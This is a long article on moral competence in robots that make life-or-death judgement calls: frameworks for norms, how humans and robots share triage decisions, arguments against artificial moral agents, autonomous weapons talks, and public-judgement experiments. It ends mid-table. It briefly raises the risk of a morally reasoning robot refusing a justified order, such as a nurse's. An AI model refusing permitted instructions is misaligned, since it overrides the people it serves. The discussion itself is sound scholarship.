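# Moral reasoning in robots that make judgement calls where human lives are at stake

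## What makes a robot's decision a moral one

Researchers in robotics, psychology and philosophy study moral reasoning in robots. They try to build machines that choose acceptably when a choice may hurt someone, and to evaluate machines that others have built. These choices come up in ordinary jobs. A self-driving car on a busy street detects a boy running after his ball, too close for braking alone to save him. The car could swerve into a parked car, but a person is sitting in it. A care robot's cancer patient begs for more morphine, but the doctor who must approve the dose does not answer. A rescue robot at an earthquake site hears two faint voices in the rubble, a child's and an older adult's, and must choose which to follow first.

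The roboticist Matthias Scheutz described the car's predicament in *The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (2014). The other two cases come from Bertram Malle, a psychologist at Brown University, who described them in an interview with Kevin Stacey the same year and used them again in a Robohub essay, *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015).

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and chooses some of its actions without a person directing each one. It faces a judgement call when no single instruction settles the choice, because norms conflict, the facts are uncertain or nobody foresaw the case. In Scheutz's version of the care robot case, the facts are clear and only the norms conflict. The patient is in excruciating pain, the wireless link to the supervisor is down, and the robot knows that the drug would do no harm. With real morphine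 the facts would be uncertain too, because too large a dose can stop a patient's breathing. That risk is much of the reason anyone giving it has to ask a doctor first.

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) defines a norm as an instruction to perform, or not to perform, a type of action in a given context, provided that enough members of a community follow it and demand that each other do so. This demand separates a norm, such as queuing for coffee, from a common habit, such as putting milk in it. Norms can be prescriptions, which cover what an agent should do (relieve the patient's pain), prohibitions, which cover what it must not do (give medicine without approval), or permissions, which cover what it may do (help the patient into a more comfortable position, which Scheutz's robot offers first).

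Malle and Scheutz (2015) hold in *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?* that moral decision making differs from other decision making only in that a system of moral norms guides and constrains the choice. By that test, a care robot that knocks before entering a bedroom, out of respect for the patient's privacy, is making a small moral decision, even though no one's life is at stake. Most moral decisions are not dilemmas, in which every available action, including doing nothing, breaks a norm or harms someone. Philosophers dispute whether "genuine" dilemmas exist. Scheutz leaves that dispute aside and uses the word for cases in which moral requirements conflict and people often disagree about what to do.

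### How an everyday task turns into a moral choice

Scheutz argued in 2014 that any ordinary decision from daily life, not just those facing cars and care robots, can turn into one where each option may harm somebody. He notes that robots already make limited decisions on their own. They do so in an open world, where people and events turn up that no designer anticipated, and designers have even less control over a robot that learns on the job. Designers build in precautions, such as obstacle avoidance in a robot or, in Malle's example, a switch that turns off a hot iron after a while. These protect people in the situations the designers thought of, but in other situations the same machine can do harm without detecting it.

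Scheutz starts with small examples. A robot vacuum cleaner starts up while a cat is sitting on it, and the frightened cat jumps off and sprains its ankle. A delivery robot in a warehouse stops abruptly because a worker has come close, and the worker, who was about to dash past, runs into it. Neither robot can detect the harm it caused, so neither can learn to avoid it. Scheutz generalises from these examples because they don't depend on the type of robot or the type of person. The decision algorithms of the time took no moral considerations into account. He concludes that robots will go on hurting people and that, short of a ban, which he thinks is unrealistic, the only way to limit the harm is to build robots that can detect and resolve morally charged situations. Scheutz and Malle (2014), in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, likewise call such situations inevitable for robots in human societies.

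The examples support only part of this argument. The cat was hurt during an ordinary chore, but the vacuum cleaner did not face a dilemma, because the cat would probably have been fine if the machine had started slowly. That case supports better safety engineering at least as much as it supports moral reasoning. Only cases like the car and the care robot leave no harmless option. Scheutz does not prove that every task can lead to such a situation, but he hardly needs to, since it is enough that a designer cannot tell in advance which tasks will.

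His "only way" claim is less secure, because a builder can also narrow the robot's job or hand the choice to a person, and people dispute whether anyone should build artificial moral agents (machines that take moral considerations into account in their own decisions). Malle replies that human behaviour varies too much for a robot to look after people or teach them using prior programming alone. A robot limited to scripted actions will therefore be bad at the work people wanted it to do.

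### Why "never harm a person" gives no answer

A rule such as "never harm a person" excludes every action that harms someone and leaves the robot to choose from the rest. If a self-driving car cannot brake in time and would also harm someone by swerving or driving straight on, the rule excludes all three actions and provides no way to choose the least bad one. Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm through inaction, has the same problem.

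Scheutz reaches this point by repeatedly repairing a simple robot. The robot has a rule of the form "in situation S, do A", but A is morally impermissible in S.

1. The designer adds a list of impermissible actions, and the robot skips whatever is on it. The robot may now just stand there, and in some situations standing there is wrong.
2. The designer puts "no action" on the list. The robot has to do something else, B, but B may be impermissible as well.
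3. The designer has the robot collect every action that is applicable in S and not on the list, and take the best one. If all actions are on the list, the collection is empty and the rule returns nothing. The robot does nothing, which the list forbids.
4. The designer adds a fallback: when the collection is empty, take the action with the highest utility, a number for how well an action serves the robot's goals. Nothing ties that number to how badly somebody gets hurt.
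5. The designer rewrites the utility so that moral harms and benefits count in it.

The last repair is the serious one, and Scheutz spends most of his effort on it. The robot may not know the values it is meant to add up, and finding them out can be risky. He imagines a military transport vehicle carrying wounded soldiers that receives a call from a missing soldier behind enemy lines. To decide whether a rescue is possible, the vehicle would need to know how strong the enemy is, but the detour to find out would endanger the wounded. Combining moral costs with ordinary ones is also difficult. Suppose a robot finds a badly injured person and can either carry them to hospital or call for help and wait. If carrying them uses a lot of energy, adding up the costs may favour waiting. Most people would say that energy should not count here, but it should on a normal day, so the balance between the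 two sorts of cost has to change with the situation. The robot may also have a second or less to do the calculation.

Some moral principles may not belong in the sum. Scheutz cites the dictum that "rights trump utility", meaning that no amount of benefit makes it acceptable to kill someone. But taking the right to life out of the calculation leaves the collection in step 3 empty again whenever every option is likely to kill.

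He concludes that simple rules and simple utility calculations are "doomed to fail" in dilemmas. This follows logically for the first three repairs, but for the moral utility function it is a prediction about what a robot can know and compute in time. Engineers can test that prediction by building a robot that uses the function.

### The components of moral competence

People do not have the numbers either. Scheutz suggests that a human carer in the robot's place would decide based on how bad the pain is, how much empathy they feel, how willing they are to ignore a strict order, and whether they could justify the decision to the supervisor afterwards. He wants robots to have explicit representations of obligations, norms and values so that they can do something similar. He and Malle drew up a framework for what else robots would need. *Moral Competence in Social Robots* (Malle and Scheutz,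 2014) lists four components of human moral competence, and their 2015 paper lists five.

| 2014 | 2015 | What the care robot would use it for |
|---|---|---|
| A system of norms, with the language and concepts to communicate about them | A system of norms | Knowing that it should relieve pain and must not give medicine without approval |
| (included in the row above) | A moral vocabulary | Having concepts such as "forbidden", "blame" and "excuse" to think and talk with |
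| Moral cognition and affect | Moral cognition and affect | Noticing that somebody skipped a dose, and judging how much blame they deserve |
| Moral decision making and action | Moral decision making and action | Choosing between giving the drug and waiting |
| Moral communication | Moral communication | Explaining to the supervisor why it broke the rule |

The 2015 list adds no new ability. The vocabulary, previously part of the norm system, became a separate element because all the others draw on it. An agent needs words and concepts to represent norms, to judge and decide by them, and to blame, justify or forgive. Separating it was also practical, because Malle and Scheutz thought a team could build a structured set of moral keywords well before a robot could make a decent moral decision. Their first attempt sorted these words into three groups: norms and the qualities of agents, violations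 and violators, and responses to violations.

People can have some components of moral competence without others. Young children, for example, recognise many norm violations but struggle to apply norms when planning their own actions. A robot could likewise serve as a security monitor that recognises violations without being trusted to make decisions. Malle and Scheutz also distinguish moral competence from moral agency, which scholars have linked to consciousness, a soul and free will. For competent decisions, they require only that the robot can weigh its options, choose one, and take blame into account the next time. They do not require feelings, citing evidence that people can make moral judgements without much emotion, although they expect that a robot which condemned the beating of a child in a flat voice would upset listeners.

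The framework lists what ordinary people expect of one another and is not meant to determine what "true" moral competence is. Psychologists can study these expectations, but the framework leaves open whether a robot that meets all of them also does what is right. In the Robohub essay, Malle says a robot should learn "the norms of its community", as a newborn child should. A robot in a community with bad norms would therefore learn bad norms.

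### The Navy's project and the gap it was meant to close

Much of this thinking contributed to Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots, a project that the US Department of Defense funded in 2014 through the Office of Naval Research. Tufts University lists team members from Tufts, Brown, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), Georgetown and Yale. Tucker (2014), in *Now The Military Is Going To Build Robots That Have Morals*, put the funding at $7.5 million over five years. Paul Bello, who directed the Navy's cognitive science programme, told him that unmanned systems were still "dumb" compared with a human but were gaining automation faster than before. Scheutz led the project, with Malle and Selmer Bringsjord of RPI as co-leaders. Malle's laboratory was to study how moral competence works in people, and the computer scientists were to turn the findings into software. The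 psychologists would then test whether members of the public found the resulting robot's explanations convincing and would leave a relative in its care.

Scheutz described the goal in Rensselaer's *Teaching robots right from wrong* as the ability to learn, reason with, act upon and talk about the laws and conventions "on which humans tend to agree". That is a sensible starting point, but people often disagree about the kind of dilemmas he describes. A robot could master every shared norm and still have no basis for deciding what to do when it hears the two voices in the rubble.

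Even the shared norms were poorly understood. Malle and Scheutz wrote in 2015 that research offered little guidance on how the human mind represents its network of norms. They were fairly confident of three properties: particular contexts activate particular norms, people keep updating them, and their order of importance shifts with the situation. In *How to Build a Moral Robot*, a 2016 video report by Kristen Clark for IEEE Spectrum, Scheutz said the main obstacle to building one was not knowing how people represent moral norms or reason with them. Three years later, according to *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, there was still no solid cognitive or computational model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

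Scheutz argued in 2014 that roboticists should not wait for the psychologists, and he gave them nine questions to start on, from how a robot detects a morally charged context to whether people will accept moral robots. Anyone who builds or judges such a robot has to take the questions in some order. The builder first decides which choices to leave to the robot, then finds out what people expect of a robot that must choose, and measures which norms they hold and what brings those norms to mind. Next, the builder needs an account of how people judge hard cases, and then a way to put norms into a form that a machine can use and learn. The robot then has to recognise from its sensor data which norms apply, choose an action when they conflict, and check the action before carrying it out. It also has to explain its choice, or its refusal of an order, to the people affected. Finally, someone has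 to test whether its judgement is sound.

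## Deciding which choices to leave to the robot

A robot that sorts casualties makes many choices that need no moral thought, such as which way to drive around a fallen beam. Its builder can set those aside and list the choices that may help or harm somebody. The builder then asks four questions about each one.

1. How long can it wait? A supervisor who needs a minute to understand the scene cannot help with a choice that falls due in two seconds.
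2. Can the robot reach a person? Radio links fail under rubble, and a supervisor who is watching six robots may be out of reach even when the link works.
3. Can anyone undo the harm? A wrong turn usually costs a minute or two. If a robot labels a living casualty as dead and the rescuers walk past, nobody can put that right later.
4. Who answers for the result? The builder should be able to name someone who understands what the robot can do and has the authority to change it.

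Time and contact settle whether a person could make the choice at all. The other two questions bear on whether a person should.

### Four ways to share a decision

In the simplest arrangement, a person decides, and the robot only gathers information or carries out orders. This suits choices where norms conflict and the harm would be permanent, provided the choice can wait. But in an emergency, someone who has to decide everything falls behind, and casualties get worse in the meantime.

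The robot can also advise and leave the decision to the person. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) point out in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that such a robot needs no model of moral values, because it makes no decisions itself. They expect that its advice can bias people without their noticing and won't reduce their workload. Some users still want this kind of help. In *Applying Ground Robot Fleets in Urban Search*, Zhou, Twardy and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with eight police officers in Virginia and concluded that ground robots could take over some of the mental arithmetic and improvised coordination in a search for a missing person.

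A robot that acts unless stopped announces its next action and proceeds if nobody objects. This works for routine choices that are too numerous for one person, so long as the supervisor can follow what is happening. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) writes that effective oversight requires the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and fitting intentions. A supervisor without these becomes a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine who takes the blame for failures that others built into it. Longo adds that a log may record that an operator approved a casualty's category without recording how uncertain that category was.

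Finally, the robot can act alone. Van der Waa and colleagues reserve this for work that happens too fast for people, such as missile defence, or that takes place where communication is unreliable, such as underground search and rescue. People still have some control, because they can instruct the robot beforehand and correct it afterwards.

A builder chooses among these arrangements for each decision, and one robot may use all of them. In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and Porter (2025) propose a medical system that handles some patients by itself and only advises on others, based on criteria that people set in advance.

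The four questions lead to a rough rule. If a choice can wait and the harm would be permanent, a person decides, with the robot's advice if it has information the person lacks. If mistakes are easy to correct, the robot can act unless a person stops it, which leaves that person free for harder cases. If the choice cannot wait or the communication link is down, the robot acts alone, but only where somebody has agreed in advance what it may do and will take responsibility for the result.

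### Working through the list for casualty sorting

The table applies the rule to a robot that moves around a disaster site, examines people and gives each a priority for treatment. The entries are examples, and a real rescue service would fill them in differently.

| Decision | Time and contact | Can anyone undo it? | Who answers | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which area to search next | Minutes; link usually works | Mostly, by turning back | Search coordinator | Robot acts unless stopped |
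| Telling a bystander to press on a bleeding wound | Seconds | Mostly | The doctor who approved the instruction | Robot acts alone |
| Giving a casualty a first priority | About a minute | Yes, if someone checks again soon | Triage officer | Robot advises |
| Treating a casualty as dead | Can wait for rescuers | No | Medic on site | Person decides |
| Giving one of two people the last place in an ambulance | Minutes; link usually works | No | Triage officer | Person decides |
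| Which of two trapped people to help first, with no link | Seconds or minutes; no contact | No | Commander who set the instructions | Robot acts alone, as instructed |

A casualty's first triage priority counts as reversible because triage happens more than once. *Consciousness Detection on Injured Simulated Patients Using Manual and Automatic Classification* describes an emergency technician sorting casualties at the scene, hospital staff possibly sorting them again, and a surgeon or critical care specialist setting priorities for treatment. An early mistake does less damage if the casualty lives long enough for somebody to catch it. Longo would let a drone swarm search, map and detect hazards by itself, which gives it a little more freedom in the search than the table does. He would leave people in charge of rescue priorities, risks to responders and exceptional cases.

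The last row, Malle's case of two people calling from the rubble with the radio link cut, is the difficult one. If the commander forbids the robot to choose, it stands still and both people may die. If the commander tells it to go to whoever is nearest, the commander has still made a moral decision, but about a type of case and without knowing who would be trapped. Some situations will not fit any such instruction, so sorting the decisions reduces the robot's need for moral reasoning but does not remove it.

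Álvarez-García, Cámara-Anguita and colleagues (2021), in *Development of the Aerial Remote Triage System using drones*, drew the same line at death. Their procedure is for sites that rescuers cannot enter yet, for instance because of gas or radiation. A drone's loudspeaker asks people who can walk to remain standing and the others to move in some way. The assessment then covers heavy bleeding, walking, consciousness and signs of life, in that order. Casualties who are bleeding heavily are red, the highest priority. Of the others, those who can walk are green, those who cannot walk but respond are yellow, and those who are unconscious but show signs of life are red.

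The first version marked everyone else black, the usual code for the dead. After comments at an international meeting, the team replaced it with violet, for suspected death, because they did not consider it ethical to classify a person as dead from a distance. First responders have to check each violet casualty when they reach the site.

The team asked 15 experts about the procedure. About two thirds agreed with assigning violet to an unconscious person who shows no signs of life, but the team required about three quarters. After watching drone footage, only half thought a drone was useful for spotting breathing in an unconscious person, which is a good reason not to let it pronounce anyone dead. But violet protects a living casualty only if someone comes back in time, so it will have much the same effect as the old colour if rescuers leave violet casualties until last.

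### Experiments on shared triage

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, have compared three of the arrangements in a simulated hospital during a pandemic. They wanted to measure meaningful human control, a term from the debate on autonomous weapons. It means roughly that a system responds to people's moral reasons and that its actions trace back to someone who understands them. In the simulation, patients arrive quickly and the player sends each one to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There are too few beds, and patients deteriorate while they wait.

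Van der Waa and colleagues first tested the software with seven health professionals. It advised them on every patient, then shared the patients with them, and finally sorted all the patients itself using answers they had given about their values. Three liked advice best, and two wanted advice combined with sharing. All seven found full autonomy uncomfortable. One said of the software's explanations, "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients".

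The advice round also exposed a danger that people who formally make every decision can still hand over much of the judgement to the software. Many of the professionals took the software's disagreement as a sign to change their minds. One explained that "all those other doctors probably know best". But the researchers had built the advice from the choices of ten people without medical expertise, who had judged the patients with no limit on beds.

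When the professionals shared the patients with the software, it was supposed to keep the routine ones and pass on the morally difficult ones. Most of them had trouble keeping track of the overall situation. They felt they had to watch the software's patients as well as their own, because each bed it assigned limited what they could do next. A builder's list can miss this because it treats decisions one at a time, and a series of harmless decisions may use up the last bed.

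The software's rules show that even a simple program can contain many moral judgements. Each patient scored 3, 2 or 1 for severe, average or mild symptoms. The program then added 0.25 for each of the user's preferences that the patient matched and subtracted 0.25 for each one the patient went against. These preferences could cover age, profession, gender and family situation. A score of 2.5 or more meant intensive care, and 1.5 or more meant the ward. A patient with average symptoms who matched two preferences and went against none therefore qualified for intensive care, while one with severe symptoms who went against three and matched none did not. When two patients tied for the last bed, the sharing version let the human choose, and the autonomous version gave the bed to whichever patient was first in the queue.

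Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) then ran a larger experiment with 21 people from outside medicine. Each sorted 16 patients alone and then did three more rounds, one per arrangement, in random order. A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the ethical guidelines, and overall 54% did. Compliance was highest with sharing, followed by advice, while full autonomy did not do significantly better than people working alone. Advice and sharing also left the most patients alive, according to a health model that the team does not claim is medically valid. When the software decided everything, participants felt less moral strain and found the collaboration less believable.

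Longo cites this experiment as suggesting that advice and delegation preserve engagement and ethical compliance better than autonomous triage, but it suggests this only for the software tested. Participants learned to bend the guidelines for one patient to keep a bed free for a sicker one later, which improved their compliance across the whole group. The software could not adapt to this change in strategy. A program that planned ahead might have done much better alone. Participants also all did the round without help first, so practice may explain some of the later improvement.

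The evidence on control is weaker than the paper's abstract implies. According to the abstract, people could exercise more control when they received advice or shared the work. Yet participants' ratings of their control and of their contentment with the decisions did not differ significantly between the arrangements. Their stated values also had no measurable relation to the team's decisions, even when the software was using a model of those values. Van den Bosch and colleagues suspect that their questionnaire was a poor way to find out what people value. A robot that acts alone on its owner's values would need an accurate way to identify them.

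### The case against artificial moral agents

Some philosophers would keep all moral decisions with people. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building such agents and judged them inadequate. A group of machine ethicists and commentators replied point by point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019). They disagree with each other about much of the critique, but all think research on artificial moral agents is worthwhile.

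One reason given for building machines that reason morally is that they are inevitable. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a machine can be in a morally charged situation without having a moral role. Their example is Corti, software that warns emergency call handlers when a caller may be having a heart attack. A life is at stake, but the call handler makes the final decision.

Susan and Michael Anderson accept the distinction. They say they never claimed that machines must take over such roles, and they would keep people involved wherever the ethics is in dispute. But they consider it inevitable that autonomous machines will do things that matter ethically, which creates a need for machine ethics. Adam Poulsen rejects inevitability as a reason and cites the worldwide shortage of carers instead. Fabio Fossa argues that if a job requires moral agency when a human does it, automating the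 job gives the machine the moral role too. On his account, the builder's choice is which jobs to automate. This seems right for a robot working without a radio link, but Corti shows that a builder can sometimes split a job and leave the moral part with a person.

Preventing harm is the second reason, and it was Scheutz's main one. Much of the harm that robots do calls for better safety engineering, as the example of the cat on the vacuum cleaner suggested. Poulsen partly agrees. He thinks a surgical robot should simply be safe, because stopping to weigh values during an operation could injure the patient. He says a care robot is different because good care depends on what the individual values, but he would still let it make moral decisions only in situations that people have defined beforehand.

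Builders also need to show that a robot deserves the public's trust, because people can trust too easily, as the Dutch professionals did when they deferred to ten laypeople.

A robot that is a moral agent might also prevent immoral use by refusing a wicked order. But it could also refuse an order it should obey, such as one from a nurse who has a good reason to break a rule. The Andersons want machines that cannot act unethically, and they would blame the designers and builders for any unethical behaviour.

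The fifth reason is that machines could reason about morality better than humans do. This claim needs a standard for better reasoning, and people disagree about the standard. Poulsen limits his robots' moral freedom because he sees no absolute moral truths to build into them.

The last reason for building these machines, that doing so would teach us about human morality, is the easiest to defend because it does not require anyone to sell or deploy one. The roboticist Alan Winfield studies the scientific question of whether a computer can model moral behaviour at all, but he remains sceptical about using such machines in the real world.

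### Are true dilemmas too rare to matter?

Another objection is that robots hardly ever have to choose whom to hurt, so builders should work on braking distances and leave the dilemmas to philosophers. This is partly right for cars, because a car that slows down early enough avoids most situations in which it would have to choose.

But judgement calls include more than dilemmas, and driverless taxis have faced several kinds. In January 2026 a car run by the American company Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica. The company said the car braked hard but could not stop in time. The scene resembles Scheutz's example of the boy and his ball, but the important judgement was the earlier one about how fast to pass a school when parked vehicles block the view. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and Waymo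 cars stopped in the road. According to Waymo, its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff, and the requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them. The company also recalled its software that month because cars had broken a clear norm by driving past stopped school buses.

None of these incidents involved a choice between victims. A few incidents cannot establish how often such choices occur, but they show that a car needs judgement in ordinary driving about speed, uncertainty and when to ask for help, and that a builder cannot assume a person will be available. Ben Byford similarly argues, in his reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, that people in self-driving vehicles do not stay alert, so it may be safer never to hand control back to them at short notice.

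### Weapons

The case for letting machines decide is most contentious in war. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots could eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it has confirmed its target. It feels no fear or anger and does not take revenge. It could also report violations that soldiers might conceal. For Arkin's argument to hold, robots need not be perfect, only better than the soldiers they replace. But they would have to distinguish fighters from civilians and from fighters who are surrendering, which takes an understanding of context as well as good sensors.

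Opponents of autonomous weapons raise two objections, which van der Waa and colleagues describe as drivers of the debate on human control. There might be nobody to hold accountable if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and many people believe that no machine should ever decide to take a human life. Evidence that machines would cause fewer deaths does not answer the second objection, which is about who decides. Critics of that objection can ask whether civilians should bear a higher risk so that a human makes the choice.

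Some writers think the division between human and machine decisions is too sharp. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2024) describes five patterns of control and argues that the right one depends on the setting and on the people and systems available. *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems* (2025) goes further, arguing that even a weapon operating without supervision can remain under human control if it extends its user's will rather than replacing it. That argument might satisfy someone worried about accountability, but probably not someone who objects to any machine selecting human targets.

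States have spent more than a decade discussing machines that kill without human control. They do so under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The treaty's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a commitment to binding rules. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* reports that seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on limits to such machines. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, and that large arms producers including the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

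The conference agreed that a group of government experts will spend two years developing an international instrument and will recommend its legal form. A binding protocol is still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which regretted a missed opportunity, wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Since any one party can block a decision, some observers and former military officials told states to be ready to consider negotiating outside the convention.

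## Finding out what people expect of a robot that must choose

When a builder leaves a choice to the robot, somebody has to say what a good choice would be. A natural standard is what people would expect of a human in the robot's place. Few would forgive a rescuer who heard two voices in the rubble and stood still because he could not pick one, so by that standard the robot presumably shouldn't stand still either. But people may expect something else of a machine, which psychologists can test by telling the same story twice, once about a human and once about a robot.

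Many people would rather the machine did not choose at all. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray (2018) report nine studies in which participants disliked machines making moral decisions about driving, law, medicine and war. Bigman and Gray argue that this is partly because machines lack a complete mind. This dislike is a reason to leave fewer choices to robots, but it doesn't show how robots should make the choices that remain.

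### The coal-mine experiments

Malle, Scheutz and three colleagues published the first direct comparison of what people expect of humans and robots in 2015, based on two online experiments with 316 people. They adapted the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. They set their version in a coal mine, where either a human or a robot could plausibly be at the switch.

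In the story, a repairman or "an advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" is inspecting the rails and sees four miners in a train that has lost its brakes and steering. If the train stays on its track, it will hit a wall and kill them. The repairman or robot can switch it onto a side rail, but it would then kill a single miner who is working there with a headset on to block the noise of a power tool. Participants then learn whether the repairman or robot diverted the train.

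Participants judged whether the decision was morally wrong and how much blame the repairman or robot deserved. The researchers asked about blame separately because a person in a dilemma may do something wrong and still not deserve blame. Participants also explained their answers in their own words.

In the second experiment, people were more likely to fault a human than a robot for diverting the train, but more likely to fault a robot for leaving it alone. Among those who read that the train was diverted, 49% called this wrong when a human did it and 13% when a robot did. Among those who read that it was left alone, 15% called this wrong for the human and 30% for the robot.

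In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle then ran a follow-up with 199 people. They changed the story so that the single miner's death is the means of saving the other four, because hitting the miner slows the train. In the 2015 story, the death was a side effect of switching rails. People usually object more to killing someone as a means than as a side effect, and theories of moral judgement disagree about why.

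This time participants judged the human and the robot alike.

| | Human, 2015 | Robot, 2015 | Either one, follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called diverting the train wrong | 49% | 13% | 36% |
| Called doing nothing wrong | 15% | 30% | 16% |
| Average blame for diverting (0–100) | 60 | 40 | 41.6 |
| Average blame for doing nothing (0–100) | 12 | 29 | 21.5 |

In their wrongness judgements, people had become much stricter about a robot that sacrificed the miner, while their view of a human who did so had changed less. Disapproval of the sacrifice, counting human and robot together, had risen only from about 30% to 36%. This surprised Scheutz and Malle, who expected more people to object when the story stressed using one person to save others.

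Each participant in the follow-up also judged the other agent making the same decision, and the order mattered. When people judged the robot first, 33% said it was wrong to divert the train, but only 24% said so after judging a human who had done the same. The shift was larger for inaction. Only 14% condemned the human for doing nothing when they judged him first, compared with 35% of those who had just judged a passive robot. Scheutz and Malle speculate that people expect a machine to do nothing, and that a human who also does nothing then seems too much like a machine. But each group had only about 50 people, so the nine-point difference for the robot amounts to four or five answers.

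Scheutz and Malle also doubted their main explanation. The 2015 text was slightly ambiguous, and readers could take the single miner's death as a means or as a side effect. Participants may have read it one way for the human and the other way for the robot, in which case the wording caused the original difference. The follow-up also described miners who "can be saved" and "would survive", which the 2015 text did not, and such wording may itself affect people's judgement. They wanted someone to test a story in which the death was purely a side effect.

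A third paper, *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), made the finding look even more fragile. It used drawings of the scene with a mechanical-looking robot, a humanoid robot, a stationary AI or a human. The difference between human and robot appeared with the mechanical robot but not with the humanoid one. Malle and Scheutz's laboratory, which produced the paper, had also found that the difference could disappear when the story's wording emphasised the victim, as in "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of the neutral "switch the train onto the side rail".

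The 2016 paper describes the original finding as a full reversal, with people blaming robots more for standing by than for acting. The wrongness judgements in the table do reverse, but people still blamed the robot more for diverting the train than for standing by, though the difference was smaller than for the human.

Other researchers have found that people condemn a sacrifice more when the robot making it looks creepy than when it looks pleasant. *A systematic review of moral agency in artificial agents* (Tok, Powell and Guellaï, 2026), which draws on 36 studies, lists human-like behaviour and cultural context among the factors that lead people to see a machine as a moral agent. A judgement that depends on a robot's appearance is a poor guide to what the robot ought to do. It still matters to a manufacturer, because people could react differently to the same decision by two robots with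 the same software.

### A drone strike with a child in the blast zone

*AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2019) takes its dilemma from the film *Eye in the Sky*. Terrorists are preparing a suicide bombing, and military and legal commanders have approved a missile strike on them. Then a child enters the blast zone. A human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI either launches the missile or cancels the strike.

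The first of their three studies had 720 participants. Before comparing the answers, the researchers removed everyone whose comments rejected the idea of a machine making moral decisions, for example because it was "merely programmed". This excluded 29% of those who had read about the AI and 51% of those who had read about the drone. Among those who remained, 26% thought the pilot was wrong to cancel and 15% thought he was wrong to launch. For the AI and the drone combined, 20% thought it was wrong to cancel and 28% thought it was wrong to launch.

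People criticised the human more for acting in the coal mine case, but here they criticised him more for holding back, even though that protected the child. A general preference for machines that sacrifice one person to save many cannot explain both results.

Malle and his colleagues thought that people might assign different duties to the pilot and the machine, or might excuse them differently. In the next two studies, they asked what the pilot or machine should do before revealing what it did. About 83% wanted the pilot to launch, and the figures for the AI (83%) and the drone (80%) were not significantly different. Since people assigned the same duty to all three, the researchers concluded that people excused them differently. A pilot who launches can say that his commanders approved it, while one who cancels has gone against them. People may see a machine as outside the chain of command.

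To test this, they told some participants that the commanders had given the pilot full authority to decide. The extra blame he received for cancelling dropped from over 20 points to 8.5. That fits the explanation, but the effect fell just short of statistical significance, and the researchers call the evidence tentative. The exclusions are another weakness, because the researchers compared everybody's opinion of the pilot with the opinions of only the half or so who could accept a moral drone, and those people may differ from the rest in other ways. The researchers reply that most of the people they removed gave the machine little or no blame whatever it did, so including them would have lowered the averages without changing the pattern.

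### Do people want machines to count lives?

The 2015 experiments led to the popular summary that people want robots to be utilitarian, which here means choosing whatever saves the most lives. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) cites a set of more than 80 experiments whose authors similarly concluded that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions.

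People do not always want a machine to aim for the greatest total benefit. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 people, in which a robot could rescue either one innocent victim of an accident or two people who were to blame for it. Participants thought better of the robot that rescued the innocent victim. *The Alignment Target Problem* (Chen and Xie, 2026) cites research by Kneer and Viehoff on sharing scarce resources, which found that people want fairness put ahead of total benefit more often when an AI decides than when a human does. This matters for a robot that sorts casualties, because fairness and total benefit can favour different patients.

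The pattern is more complicated in medicine. In eight experiments with 5,837 people, participants approved less of a doctor who withdrew life support if the doctor was an AI rather than a human, even when the AI only recommended withdrawal. The difference disappeared when the doctor kept life support going or actively ended the patient's life, for instance with a lethal injection. Neither a preference for robots that count lives nor a distrust of robots in decisions about lives predicts all of these results.

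Some people reject the premise of a dilemma instead of choosing between the options. A Canadian team asked in an online survey whether an automated train should divert and kill one person to save five. Only 37% said yes, whereas about 90% of the people in an earlier study accepted the same act by a human bystander. Many of those who did not say yes explained that the train should stop, or that somebody should have built it so that it could. The comparison is rough, because the two groups answered different surveys and the Canadian participants could read one another's reasons. Still, a researcher who counted only the yes and no answers would have mistaken complaints about the train's design for moral objections to sacrificing people.

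Chen and Xie ran the coal-mine story again in August 2025 with 1,002 American adults. They asked whether it was permissible to divert the train and whether the agent should do it. One group judged a repairman and a second judged a robot. A third group judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. A fourth judged the engineers for programming it to divert the train.

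| Whom participants judged | Permissible | Should do it |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

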